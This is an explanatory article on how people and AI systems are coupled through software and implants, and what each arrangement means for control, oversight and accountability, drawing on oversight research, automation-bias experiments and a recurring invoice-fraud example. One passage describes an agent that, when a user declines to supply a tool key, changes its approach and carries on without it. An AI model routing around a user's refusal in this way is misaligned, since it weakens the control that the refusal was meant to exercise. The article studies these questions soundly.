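# Forms of human-AI coupling through software and hardware, and their effects on control and accountability

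## What it means to couple a person and an AI system

Human-AI coupling is an arrangement in which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system exchange signals and jointly produce a decision or action. A doctor who reads a program's suggested diagnosis before writing a prescription is part of such an arrangement, as is a paralysed patient who moves a cursor using electrodes in the brain. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers study these arrangements, and much of their work concerns how much control the person keeps and who is accountable for a bad result.

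Suppose a company owes €40,000 to a supplier it has dealt with for years. A fraudster intercepts the supplier's invoice, alters the bank details and sends it on. The goods and the amount are right, and the company pays into the wrong account. Who could have stopped the payment?

A company's accounts clerk uses an AI system to process invoices, and a fraudulent one gets paid. Who could have stopped the payment depends on how she and the system work together. If the system only advised, it compared the invoice with the purchase order and recommended payment, but the clerk entered the transfer herself and could have stopped it by doing nothing. If the system prepared the transfer and waited for her approval, she could have stopped it only by noticing a changed account number, perhaps on her thirtieth approval that morning. If the system acted alone under her login, it sent the transfer while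 she slept, and the bank's records show her name. The best chance to prevent that came weeks earlier, when somebody decided whether the system would be allowed to pay into an account it had never used before. If the clerk works through a brain implant that turns neural signals into commands, two different errors could cause the same loss. The invoice may have fooled her into meaning to pay, or she may have correctly meant to hold the payment and the decoder, the program that infers her intention from the signals, produced "pay" instead.

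### Coupling through software and through the body

In research on human-machine systems, "coupling" has a broad sense. Schrills and Franke (2026), in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*, apply it to any method of exchanging signals that lets people and machines share the processing of information, regardless of how autonomous either side is. A narrower sense, which requires a joint decision or action, is more useful for questions of accountability because without an outcome there is nothing to hold anyone accountable for.

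Their model describes the joint work as a control loop. An agent takes in the present state (the input), compares it with a goal (the reference), acts to close the gap (the output), and repeats. A technician runs this kind of loop when reading an oven's thermometer and turning the dials to reach a target temperature, and so does an automatic controller. In a coupling, the person and the machine contribute different things to the same loop. In Schrills and Franke's example of an emergency department, an algorithm predicts from health data what resources a patient will need, while the staff know that this patient does not speak the language and will need more. They present the model as a framework for designers and say that nobody has yet validated it as a predictive theory.

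Even as only a framework, it helps to locate errors. The altered bank details corrupt the loop's input, so the money goes to the fraudster even though the goal is sensible and the payment routine works correctly. When a decoder misreads the clerk, the error occurs later, between her decision and the action, after she has understood the invoice correctly. Checking the supplier's account number would catch the fraud in either case, but only checking the clerk's intention would reveal that the decoder had misread her.

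Software coupling connects a person to an AI system through programs, accounts and ordinary screens, keyboards or speech, with no device made for the purpose in or on the body. Hardware augmentation connects them through a worn or implanted device that reads or changes bodily or neural signals. The names are slightly misleading, because a laptop is also hardware, and an implant that records brain activity needs software to interpret its recordings. The two forms differ in the channel between the person and the system. A clerk who tells her phone to pay a bill is using software coupling. If a wristband detects the electrical activity of her forearm muscles and turns it into the same instruction, she is using hardware augmentation, even though the same program may then make the payment. One person can use both at once.

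An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, such as a mail account, a browser or a payment service, with limited direction at each step. The term does not specify how a person connects to the system. An agent may wait for permission before every payment or pay a month's invoices unsupervised, and a person may instruct it through a keyboard or an implant.

### Control, oversight, responsibility and liability

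Writing on AI policy often uses one phrase for several ideas. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) describes "human agency and oversight", a common requirement for trustworthy AI, as ensuring that people remain in control of AI systems and accountable for them. It acknowledges that people disagree about what this requires. Part of the difficulty is that a person can be accountable for a system without controlling it.

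Control is the power to change what happens. The clerk has it to the extent that she can refuse, alter or reverse the payment, which requires time and information as well as permission. If a transfer goes out at two in the morning and the cancel button works for only ten minutes, a clerk who is asleep cannot use it.

Human oversight is monitoring by a person who is prepared and able to intervene to reduce risk. Oversight uses control to that end, so a clerk who could cancel any payment but never looks at one has control without exercising oversight. Recent papers define oversight differently. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines it broadly as supervision by at least one person, who typically has the authority to influence the system's operations or effects. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists the activities involved, which are monitoring, validating,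 intervening in or overriding what an automated system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate layer of safety that is effective when it reduces the frequency and severity of harms. It also takes into account the risks that human intervention introduces. A clerk who has the authority to reject payments but approves them all unread may meet a definition based on authority, but does not meet one based on results.

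According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to watch for anomalies, interpret a system's outputs, and disregard or reverse them. They are also expected to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when it is wrong. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish people in the loop, whose contribution is necessary for any result, from people on the loop, who can correct what the system does by default.

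Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit for what happened. Philosophers usually tie it to two conditions: the person had some control over the outcome, and she knew, or should have known, what she was doing. A design that takes decisions away from an overseer therefore affects blame as well as safety. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma for safety-critical work. Restricting what an overseer can do may prevent crashes, but it also weakens the causal connection between her actions and any crash that still happens, and in extreme cases it makes her a scapegoat. This undermines one reason for having a human overseer, which was to have somebody genuinely responsible. The study investigates how restrictive support affects overseers' judgements of responsibility, which could be mistaken: a clerk may feel guilty about a payment she could not have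 stopped.

Legal liability is a duty, enforceable by a court or public authority, to compensate for a harm or pay a penalty. A person or company can be liable without being at fault. Many legal systems make employers pay for wrongs their staff commit at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong. Similarly, the company that paid the fraudster may well still owe its supplier €40,000, even though everyone in the accounts department acted properly. Accountability is broader than liability. It is the duty to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, owed to someone who can demand it. The clerk may owe this duty to her manager well before anyone considers legal action.

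The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system or places it on the market, from the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. In the invoice example, the firm that sold the software is the provider, and the company that runs its payments through it is the deployer. If the company had built the software for itself, it would be both. As an employee, the clerk is neither, even in the versions of the example where her own keystroke sent the payment.

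### Two proposals from 1960, and a research programme

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) expected "very close coupling" between people and computers, well before the equipment for it existed. He compared this partnership to that of the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, in which the tree needs the wasp to reproduce and the wasp needs the tree for food. He contrasted symbiosis with two older arrangements. In the first, the machine merely extends a human arm or eye. In the second, which he thought was already common in large computer-centred control systems, designers had aimed for full automation, fallen short, and kept human operators for the functions they could not automate.

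Part of his case rested on his attempt to record what he did during working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, then compared them in a few seconds. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but he used it to propose a division of labour in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, and machines would do the routine work in between. People would also handle the very improbable cases, which he thought too numerous in total to neglect. An invoice from a trusted supplier with a new account number is one such case.

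Licklider expected this division to blur in practice. He thought that in many operations the contributions of person and computer would blend so completely that analysts would struggle to separate them, for instance when both recall relevant precedents and the computer then suggests what the person already had in mind. This makes it harder to assign blame afterwards. He also noted that instructions to computers specify steps while instructions to people specify goals, and he wanted computers to accept goals. Telling an AI agent to "pay this month's invoices" gives it a goal. He did not expect the human role to be permanent. People would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its work. He wrote that the interim, in which the partnership would flourish, might last 10, 15 or even 500 years.

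The equipment he asked for in his paper stays outside the body: a desk surface on which person and machine could both write and draw, wall displays for teams, and speech recognition with a vocabulary of about 2,000 words. A modern reader could still take the paper for a forecast of implants, because it describes brains and computers coupled very tightly.

The bodily proposal appeared six months later and was meant for space travel. *Cyborgs and Space* (Clynes and Kline, 1960) argued that adapting astronauts to space made more sense than taking an earthly environment with them. Clynes and Kline coined "cyborg" for a human body with added components that extend its self-regulation, and they insisted that this regulation work "without the benefit of consciousness", as the control of heartbeat and temperature already does. Their most concrete device was a capsule under the skin that released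 a drug slowly by osmotic pressure. Existing capsules could deliver 0.01 millilitres a day for 200 days, and a photograph in the article showed a rat carrying one. Joined to a sensor, the capsule would form a loop that measured blood pressure, compared it with a reference value and adjusted the dose according to the difference. Schrills and Franke use the same loop for human-AI work, but in Clynes and Kline's version the person has no part in running it.

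Clynes and Kline deliberately kept the astronaut out of that loop. An astronaut who had to keep adjusting equipment to stay alive would be "a slave to the machine", whereas automatic regulation would leave him free to explore and think. They made an exception for psychotic episodes. An astronaut in one might deny being ill and refuse medication, so they recommended a way for someone on Earth or a fellow crew member to trigger the drug remotely. Other people would then control a device inside the astronaut's body. The astronaut would have some control too, since Clynes and Kline also wanted him to be able to choose unconsciousness in case of extreme suffering.

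Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart turned the software route into a research programme in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force's office of scientific research. He defined his subject as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it and to solve it. His example was an architect at a screen about three feet across, with a keyboard, a pointer and a computer that Engelbart called the architect's "clerk". The architect sketches a building on a hillside, and the computer redraws it from any angle. When the computer works out that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, the architect decides what to do about it.

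Engelbart argued that a person's effectiveness depends on artifacts, language, methods of work and training together, and that changing one can alter the others. To show the effect of a tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it. The writing was slower and less precise, and he reasoned that a civilisation with no better pencil would have kept different records and probably developed different ideas. He placed the interface between person and machine where a human process meets a process of the artifact, as when a finger moves a typewriter key. On his account, any extra intelligence would belong to the whole system of trained person and equipment rather than to any one part, and he did not plan to raise anyone's native intelligence.

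The two routes began as separate proposals and differ in how much attention the person must give the machine. Licklider and Engelbart proposed machines whose output the user reads, judges and corrects, while Clynes and Kline proposed devices that the user need not notice. The separation was never complete, since Engelbart allowed that some research projects might include years of special training or even special drugs among the changes they tried. A brain implant that transmits commands belongs partly to each tradition, because it sits inside the body, like the cyborg's capsule, but the user operates it deliberately, like a keyboard.

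## How forms of coupling differ

Whether a device is in the body or on a desk does not determine how much control its user has. A clerk with a brain implant may have to issue every command herself, while a clerk at a keyboard may let a program pay invoices overnight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux instead sort human roles by what would happen if the person did nothing.

### In the loop and on the loop

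Baum and Laux compare a person in the loop, whose contribution is necessary for any output, to a gate. If a payment system needs a clerk's approval to send a transfer and she goes home early, the money isn't sent. A person on the loop is more like a switch. She can prevent, change or override the output, but the system doesn't need her to produce it. With the clerk in this role, the system would keep sending transfers after she left, including fraudulent ones she might have stopped.

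Whether a person is in the loop or on the loop depends on whether the action needs her approval, not on how hard she works. A clerk who clicks "approve" two hundred times a morning without reading anything is in the loop. Her colleague may study every outgoing payment on a dashboard and still be only on the loop, because the payments would go out without her. Baum and Laux regard the colleague's readiness to stop a bad payment as much of what oversight consists in, even though she makes no causal difference to the payments she lets through. If the company starts requiring her sign-off before any payment takes effect, she moves into the loop, however routine her signature becomes.

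When she intervenes, the result depends on her. Suppose she notices the new bank details and sends the €40,000 to the supplier's old account instead. The other payments that month would have been the same without her. If the supplier really had changed banks, she has caused a mistake that the system would not have made on its own.

One person can hold several of these roles at once, because each role applies to a particular decision, not to the whole machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks its driver to confirm every lane change, picks its own route around traffic unless she overrides it, and brakes by itself in an emergency. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to correct, but she may be able to adjust its sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within legal limits. The label "a human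 in the loop" therefore fits only the car's lane changes.

A person on the loop can act during operation, after it, or before it. In what Baum and Laux call synchronous control, she watches the system as it runs and can intervene before a decision takes effect, as the driver does with the route. In asynchronous control, she reads daily logs or weekly audits and then adjusts the system, which affects only later decisions. In anticipatory control, she sets the system's constraints and permissions before it runs. None of these counts as oversight unless she is also prepared and able to reduce risk, and Baum and Laux concede that nobody has a ground truth for "safe enough".

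Whether control counts as "during" or "after" depends little on how much time has passed. If a bank holds the day's transfers until six o'clock so that a reviewer can remove suspicious ones, she has control during the process, even over a transfer that has been waiting since morning. But if the batch cannot leave without her signature, the rule about sign-offs makes her a gate. Baum and Laux's example of delayed synchronous control, in which an organisation releases decisions only after a batch review, could fit either case.

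Control in advance resembles ordinary design, since every design choice limits what a system can do later. A choice counts as control of a running system only if it concerns one particular deployment of a system already in service and the person making it can revise it after seeing how the system behaves. Baum and Laux treat being able to revise the choice as the most important of these conditions. For example, a ban on paying new accounts is a preset limit if the company can loosen or tighten it after looking at a month's results, but it is part of the design if nobody can revisit it.

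The timing of a person's involvement also affects what they can answer for. Only someone who intervenes in real time becomes necessary to a particular decision, while someone who sets limits or reads logs shapes the process that produces all the decisions. The fraudulent payment might have satisfied every limit the company set, in which case whoever set them would have to answer for whether they were too loose. Baum and Laux suggest that limits may remain workable where AI agents act too fast, too opaquely or on too large a scale for anyone to watch. They leave developing that idea to later work and do not test it.

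A person who holds several roles can find that they conflict. A driver who must choose the destination and also supervise the driving is part of the process she is supposed to check. Baum and Laux expect her to know the process well but to lose some of her critical distance from it. An accounts clerk whose manager counts the invoices she clears has a further reason not to look for problems. If the company cannot spare a second person to watch each payment, someone elsewhere in the organisation can review overall patterns, or the software can show the clerk when her judgement departs from an independent benchmark, but neither remedy removes the conflict.

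### Levels of automation

Engineers were ranking the division of work between people and computers decades earlier. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles, whose arms and sensors an operator works from a distance. Their scale has ten levels. At the lowest, the computer gives no help at all. In the version that *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reproduces, levels 5 to 10 run as follows:

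- Level 5: the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
- Level 6: it allows the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
- Level 7: it acts, and then must inform the person.
- Level 8: it informs her only if she asks.
- Level 9: it informs her only if it decides to.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores her.

Baum and Laux argue that the step from level 5 to level 6, which the scale presents as one increment among nine, changes the person's role in kind, from gate to switch. Suppose the fraudulent invoice arrives on Friday evening and the clerk is away until Monday. At level 5 the system can't pay without her approval, so her silence has the effect of a refusal and the invoice stays in a queue all weekend. At level 6 she has an hour to object, after which the system treats her silence as consent and pays the invoice. An approval also leaves evidence that someone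 acted, whereas a lapsed veto shows only that nobody objected, which would be true even if she never saw the request.

Whether a gate is safer depends on whether the harm would come from acting or from waiting. When the person responsible is not paying attention, a gate delays the action. That delay does little harm when the action is paying an invoice, but it is disastrous when the action is applying emergency brakes.

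At levels 7 to 9 of the scale, the computer always acts without asking, and the levels differ only in whether the person finds out. Finding out affects her ability to correct the next action but gives her no power over the present one.

In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the approach by separating four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. The invoice software might read and compare documents by itself but leave the choice and the transfer to the clerk. A single number would not show this difference between stages, and the altered bank details enter at a stage that no person is watching.

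*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* calls a single scale from human control to automation "mind-limiting", because it implies that any gain in automation must reduce the person's control. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes and asks designers to aim high on both. For example, software could read, match and schedule every invoice while letting a clerk inspect, hold or reverse any of them. Achieving both is easier when the person has time to intervene. With emergency braking, a driver can have a lot of control over the system's settings but none over the braking as it happens.

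Some researchers would drop the language of loops altogether. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) accept that "in the loop" once fitted robotics, where information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to motors. A system that assesses people for loans has no such loop, because it draws on many sources and does not routinely return its verdict to them. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping her informed, normally without expecting anything from her. A company can exploit this ambiguity by advertising a human in the loop who only receives reports. Wilson and colleagues call this practice "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

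Baum and Laux also object to the spatial metaphor, so they give the existing terms a causal meaning. This resolves the ambiguity between a person being informed and being needed. It leaves out other details that Wilson and colleagues want designers to specify, such as whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person forms her own view, what she can see, and whether her intervention has any real effect. Some of these details affect how she reaches her judgement, which her causal role does not determine.

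### Complementary and hybrid judgement

Two people in the same causal role may depend on the machine to very different degrees. Baum and Laux call a coupling complementary when the person and the machine make separate assessments that are then combined. In breast cancer screening, for instance, a system flags likely abnormalities, and the radiologist examines the image herself and considers the patient's history before recommending further tests. A coupling is hybrid when the system's representations form part of what the person perceives or how she reasons.

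Coupling is complementary if the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by other means, and hybrid if her judgement could not have had the same content without the system's representations. For example, when a clerk relies on software to compare an invoice with four thousand earlier ones, the coupling is complementary because she could have done the comparison herself in a week.

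Either kind of judgement can occur in either causal role, and Baum and Laux give a case of each of the four combinations. A judge with a program that scores the risk of reoffending is in the loop, because only the judge can grant parole or pass sentence. The judgement is complementary because the judge weighs the score alongside legal reasoning and knowledge of the case. A surgeon with an augmented-reality overlay is also in the loop, since nothing happens until the surgeon acts. But the surgeon's judgement is hybrid, because the overlay merges earlier scans, live sensor data and the AI system's classification of tissues into the surgeon's field of view, showing boundaries and danger zones that the surgeon could not otherwise perceive.

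A warehouse operator who supervises a fleet of robots is on the loop. The robots navigate and pick items by default, while the operator monitors figures and camera feeds and intervenes based on an independent understanding of how a warehouse works. Because of that independent understanding, the operator's judgement complements the robots'.

The intensive-care clinician is the hardest case. An early-warning system monitors patients and raises alerts without her, but she is on the loop because she can override its priorities, change its alarm thresholds or escalate a case it has missed. After long use, however, the system's predictive models have reshaped her sense of what a dangerous decline looks like. The machine alone produces the alerts, while her judgement about when to correct them is hybrid. Baum and Laux point out that her way of seeing risk persists even when she overrides the system.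 They call the arrangement precarious because an overseer needs some ability to assess that does not come from the system she oversees. If the models underestimate the risk to certain patients, she may have learned to do the same.

The causal distinction is meant to be sharp, but the cognitive one is a matter of degree. Baum and Laux treat the surgeon as a clearer case of hybrid judgement than an analyst whose intuitions have adapted to a predictive model over the years. Nobody could name the day on which the clinician's judgement became hybrid. Whether a judgement counts as hybrid also depends on how finely one describes it. A clerk could conclude without software that an invoice "looks wrong", but perhaps not that it resembles a cluster of frauds in another country. The phrase "in principle" is also broad, since a surgeon with enough time and enough separate scans might reconstruct part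 of what the overlay shows. Baum and Laux leave measuring this spectrum to empirical research and take no position on stronger claims that person and machine share a mind.

A more practical weakness is that the test concerns what a person could have judged alone, not what she would have judged. The risk score may still influence the judge's reasoning, even if the two are separate in principle. Baum and Laux cite work by Green and Chen showing that algorithmic risk assessments can systematically alter people's decisions, and sometimes make them worse or less fair. A complementary coupling makes an independent check possible but doesn't ensure that the person carries it out.

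### User roles and mandates

A single request to an AI agent can set off hundreds of small decisions. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to run without user involvement, and treats this as separate from capability. For example, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each step, and a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised.

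Their illustration keeps the model, the tools and the request constant. A user asks an agent to help her understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and only her role changes:

- As an operator, she plans the research herself, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when she wants it.
- As a collaborator, she edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over its share at any time.
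- As a consultant, she gives preferences and feedback to an agent that leads the work. She can pause it and request changes, but she may have no way to take over or to edit its output directly.
- As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
- As an observer, she can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

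These roles do not correspond exactly to the two positions around the loop. The operator is in the loop throughout. The observer is barely on it, because her only control is to stop everything. An approver is in the loop for the actions on a list and has little part in the rest, so her control depends on how good the list is. In the illustration, she can specify some of the list in advance, such as every login page, but the agent has to recognise other consequential actions itself, which Feng and colleagues admit may be difficult. For example, if the agent treats a supplier's new account number as a routine update, it will not ask the clerk about it.

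Refusing permission may also achieve less than the approver expects, because the agent can continue the task another way. When the user in the illustration declines to supply a key for an analysis tool, the agent changes its analysis so that it doesn't need the tool. This is harmless in a research report, but a clerk who refuses one payment method may want the agent to stop rather than try another.

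*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that organisations build for themselves, uses all five roles to rate risk and requires stricter governance as autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues give a reason not to judge risk by the level of autonomy alone. If an agent needs a user's approval to earn money, but the user can approve with a click, its risks are similar to those of an agent that needs no approval.

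The proposed measure of autonomy has a related problem, which is that it partly depends on competence, something it was supposed to exclude. An evaluator first runs the agent alone, then adds human help round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. An agent that runs unsupervised but does the job badly could therefore receive a low rating, even though nobody is restraining it.

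The term "consultant" can mean either the user or the AI system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares these roles with the levels that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, where the consultant is the AI system. An AI consultant takes on a substantive role only when a person calls on it. When the user is the consultant, the agent leads and calls on her.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, proposes a separate scheme that classifies agents by whom they act for. It defines a mandate as an authorisation that states what an agent may do on a party's behalf and that the party can revoke. Agency is autonomous when no one holds a mandate over the agent, as with a program that learns a game by playing against itself, and delegated when someone does, as with a coding agent that completes a task for a developer. Symbiotic agency is delegated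 agency under a standing mandate, in which the agent stays coupled to the person's situation, estimates their condition and adapts its help within authorised bounds, as an always-present personal assistant would.

"Autonomous" therefore has two incompatible meanings. An agent that pays invoices all night, restrained only by an off-switch, is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale. For Ferreira, it is not autonomous if the company can withdraw its authority to pay. The symbiotic form also raises an issue that the five roles don't cover, because they begin with a user's request. Ferreira imagines an assistant that notices a critical warning at work, a flurry of family messages and a sign that its user has not moved for hours. Without being asked, it must decide which of these to raise, if any, and when. If it wrongly keeps quiet, the user has no proposal to approve and may have no action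 to veto.

### Six forms compared

One of the two remaining practical differences is the physical channel. Schrills and Franke observe that people usually give a machine interpreted information rather than raw signals. For example, a clerk types "hold this payment" after she has decided to hold it. With an implant, the decoder does some of that interpreting, so it can turn her intended "hold" into "pay".

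Forms of coupling also differ in how easily a person can withdraw. Ferreira separates revoking a mandate, which ends an agent's authority to act for someone, from shutting the agent down, which ends its operation. Different parties may hold these powers. When a vendor runs an agent for a customer, the customer can revoke the mandate and still depend on the vendor to shut the agent down. Withdrawal may also leave a person's habits in place. If the intensive-care clinician disconnected the warning system, she would still see her patients partly the way she learned to while using it.

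The table describes typical arrangements, and a product may combine several of them. For example, a person could use an implant to approve the actions of an agent that works across many platforms.

| Form | Causal role of the person | When she can affect an action | Judgement | Closest user role | Physical channel | Ease of withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | In the loop: she decides and acts | At the decision | Usually complementary; may become hybrid with long use | Operator | Screen, keyboard or speech | Easy to stop consulting; learned habits may remain |
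| Approval | In the loop for actions behind a gate | Before each such action | Either, depending on whether she can check independently | Approver | Screen, keyboard or speech | Easy before consent; afterwards only if the action is reversible |
| Monitoring | On the loop | During operation, or afterwards for later actions | Either: compare the warehouse operator and the clinician | Consultant or observer | Dashboards, alarms and logs | Easy if she has a working stop control and is there to use it |
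| Preset limits | On the loop | Before operation, with later revision | Usually complementary | No single role; an approver may set some | Settings and permissions on a screen | Easy to revise for future actions; no effect on past ones |
| Cross-platform delegation | On the loop by default; in the loop at any gates | Mostly before, through permissions; sometimes during or after | Either | Consultant, approver or observer | Linked accounts and programs | Harder: she may have to revoke access in several places |
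| Implants | In the loop if she issues each command; on the loop at most if the device acts automatically | At each command, or before through settings | Either; hybrid if the device supplies perceptions she could not otherwise have | Operator, when she issues commands directly | Neural signals and a decoder, sometimes with stimulation | She may be able to stop using it quickly; removal requires surgery |

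## Advice from a system to a person who decides

A system that only gives advice has an effect only through what a person does with its output. Planning departments in the United Kingdom, for example, must publish the documents that accompany a building application but must also protect the personal information in them, so officers spend much of their time blacking out names and signatures. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (Malmqvist and Barber, 2026) describes a system that helps with this work at four planning authorities. The system lists the personal details it finds in a document, each with a confidence score. An officer checks the list against the document and her knowledge of the rules, then confirms the items she wants removed. The software deletes the text only after she has confirmed.

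In a controlled test before the pilot, users accepted 92 per cent of the suggestions, and the median time per document fell from 65 seconds to 35. A high acceptance rate could mean that the suggestions were good or that people had stopped checking them. The system found only 92 per cent of the signatures in the test documents. The other 8 per cent never appeared on the list, so an officer who works through it item by item has no prompt to look for them.

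### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

A person who receives advice can make the mistake of accepting it when it is wrong or rejecting it when it is right. Automation bias leads to the first mistake. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating for 79.7 per cent of images when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

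These numbers show that experts are susceptible, but they are weak evidence of how often wrong advice misleads them in a clinic. Sánchez points out that the fake system made far more errors than real ones do, and that no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. Wrong advice from people may have a similar effect. In another experiment he reviews, the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert.

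The absence of a prompt can also mislead people. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI system missed, the readers found a median of 71 per cent when they worked alone and 39 per cent when they had the system's help. The system did not label those images as clear, but the readers seem to have taken the absence of a mark as a recommendation.

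Training doesn't reliably prevent this. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, those given advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done even worse without the course.

People can also reject correct advice, which may explain the result of a trial by Goh and colleagues. Fifty physicians worked through written cases with ordinary reference material, and half of them could also consult GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have asked poor questions, held on to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

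Holding on to a first diagnosis is an example of anchoring, in which the first answer a person considers pulls her later judgement towards it. A physician who makes her own diagnosis before consulting the system is therefore anchored to her own view. If she sees the system's diagnosis first, it may shape how she reads the symptoms, and she may never form the competing view that would have made her suspicious. Sánchez recommends that the physician make her own diagnosis first, though his account of the difference is conceptual and he has not tested it. The mammogram experiment doesn't isolate anchoring, because a radiologist could read an image correctly and still defer to the machine. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary whether the radiologist commits to a rating before or after she sees the suggestion.

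### When two judges are better than one

Suppose the accounts clerk and an advisory system each assess 100 suspicious invoices, and the only options are to pay or to hold. Working alone, the system is right about 90 and the clerk about 80. If their errors are independent, both are right about 72 invoices and both are wrong about 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the system is right about 18 and the clerk about 8.

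When they agree, the clerk has no reason to change her mind, so their joint score depends on how she settles the disagreements.

| How the clerk settles the 26 disagreements | Right advice accepted (of 18) | Wrong advice rejected (of 8) | Invoices right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always trusts herself | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| Always follows the system | 18 | 0 | 90 |
| Catches most of its errors but overrides it too often | 12 | 6 | 90 |
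| Catches most of its errors and rarely overrides it wrongly | 16 | 6 | 94 |
| Always knows which of them is right | 18 | 8 | 98 |

The fourth clerk catches three-quarters of the system's errors but also rejects six correct recommendations, so she does no better than the system alone. Let *r* be the share of wrong advice she rejects in these disagreements and *s* the share of right advice she rejects. The joint score is then 90 + 8*r* − 18*s*, which exceeds the system's 90 only if *r* is more than 2.25 times *s*. If she can't tell right advice from wrong, *r* equals *s* and the score is 90 − 10*r*, so the more often she overrides the system, the worse the pair does.

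Anchoring makes this harder by hiding the disagreements. On several of the eight invoices where the clerk would have corrected the system, she may see "pay" on the screen first and never notice that she would have said "hold".

The example also assumes that the clerk and the system make different mistakes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that human and machine judgements may be correlated because both rely on the same data or conventional assumptions. If the clerk were wrong about every invoice that the system got wrong, they could never score above 90 together, however skilfully she settled their disagreements. The fraudulent invoice for €40,000 might be one of those cases, since the goods and the amount would look right to both.

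### What experiments find on average

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the spread of individual scores and corrects for small samples. Combinations scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or AI system did better alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports more of their results. Compared with the better of the two alone, combinations did worse in decision tasks and better in creating content. They tended to outperform both when the person was better than the AI system, and to do worse than the AI system when it was the better one. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction.

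One plausible reason for the asymmetry is that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising bad advice about it.

Most of the AI systems in those experiments were not generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. From 1,955 effect sizes in 420 papers, they estimate that people working with AI outperform people alone by an effect size of 0.53, but fall short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. Tossing a coin over every disagreement would produce the same pattern. If a clerk scores 80 alone and the system scores 90, the coin toss would give her 85, which is above her own score but below the system's. The gain over people alone was largest where the AI system was the stronger of the two, as one would expect if people followed its advice part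 of the time.

The estimate of the shortfall is less secure than the estimate of the gain. It comes from only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI system by itself, and the results varied widely. Comparing a pair with whichever party scored higher in the same experiment also favours that party, because its score may be high partly by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage, so they may have missed errors made by the agents. Still, the 2024 and 2026 analyses reach the same conclusion from almost entirely different studies.

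Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) object in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments give people little chance to learn when to trust the system. They re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, of which they count 74. Studies typically had one session and no practice, and didn't tell participants which answers had been right. The median number of trials was 30. Only ten studies included conditions with feedback on the right answers. The human-AI pairs were 0.12 above the better party in those conditions and 0.17 below it in the others, although neither figure is clearly different from zero.

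The contrast was sharper when the system also explained its advice. Pairs given explanations but no feedback fell 0.31 short of the better party, while those given both came out 0.3 ahead, though that estimate is also uncertain. An explanation may only make advice more persuasive until the person can check how often the explained advice is right. Berger and colleagues stress that these are correlations, because no study in the set varied feedback experimentally.

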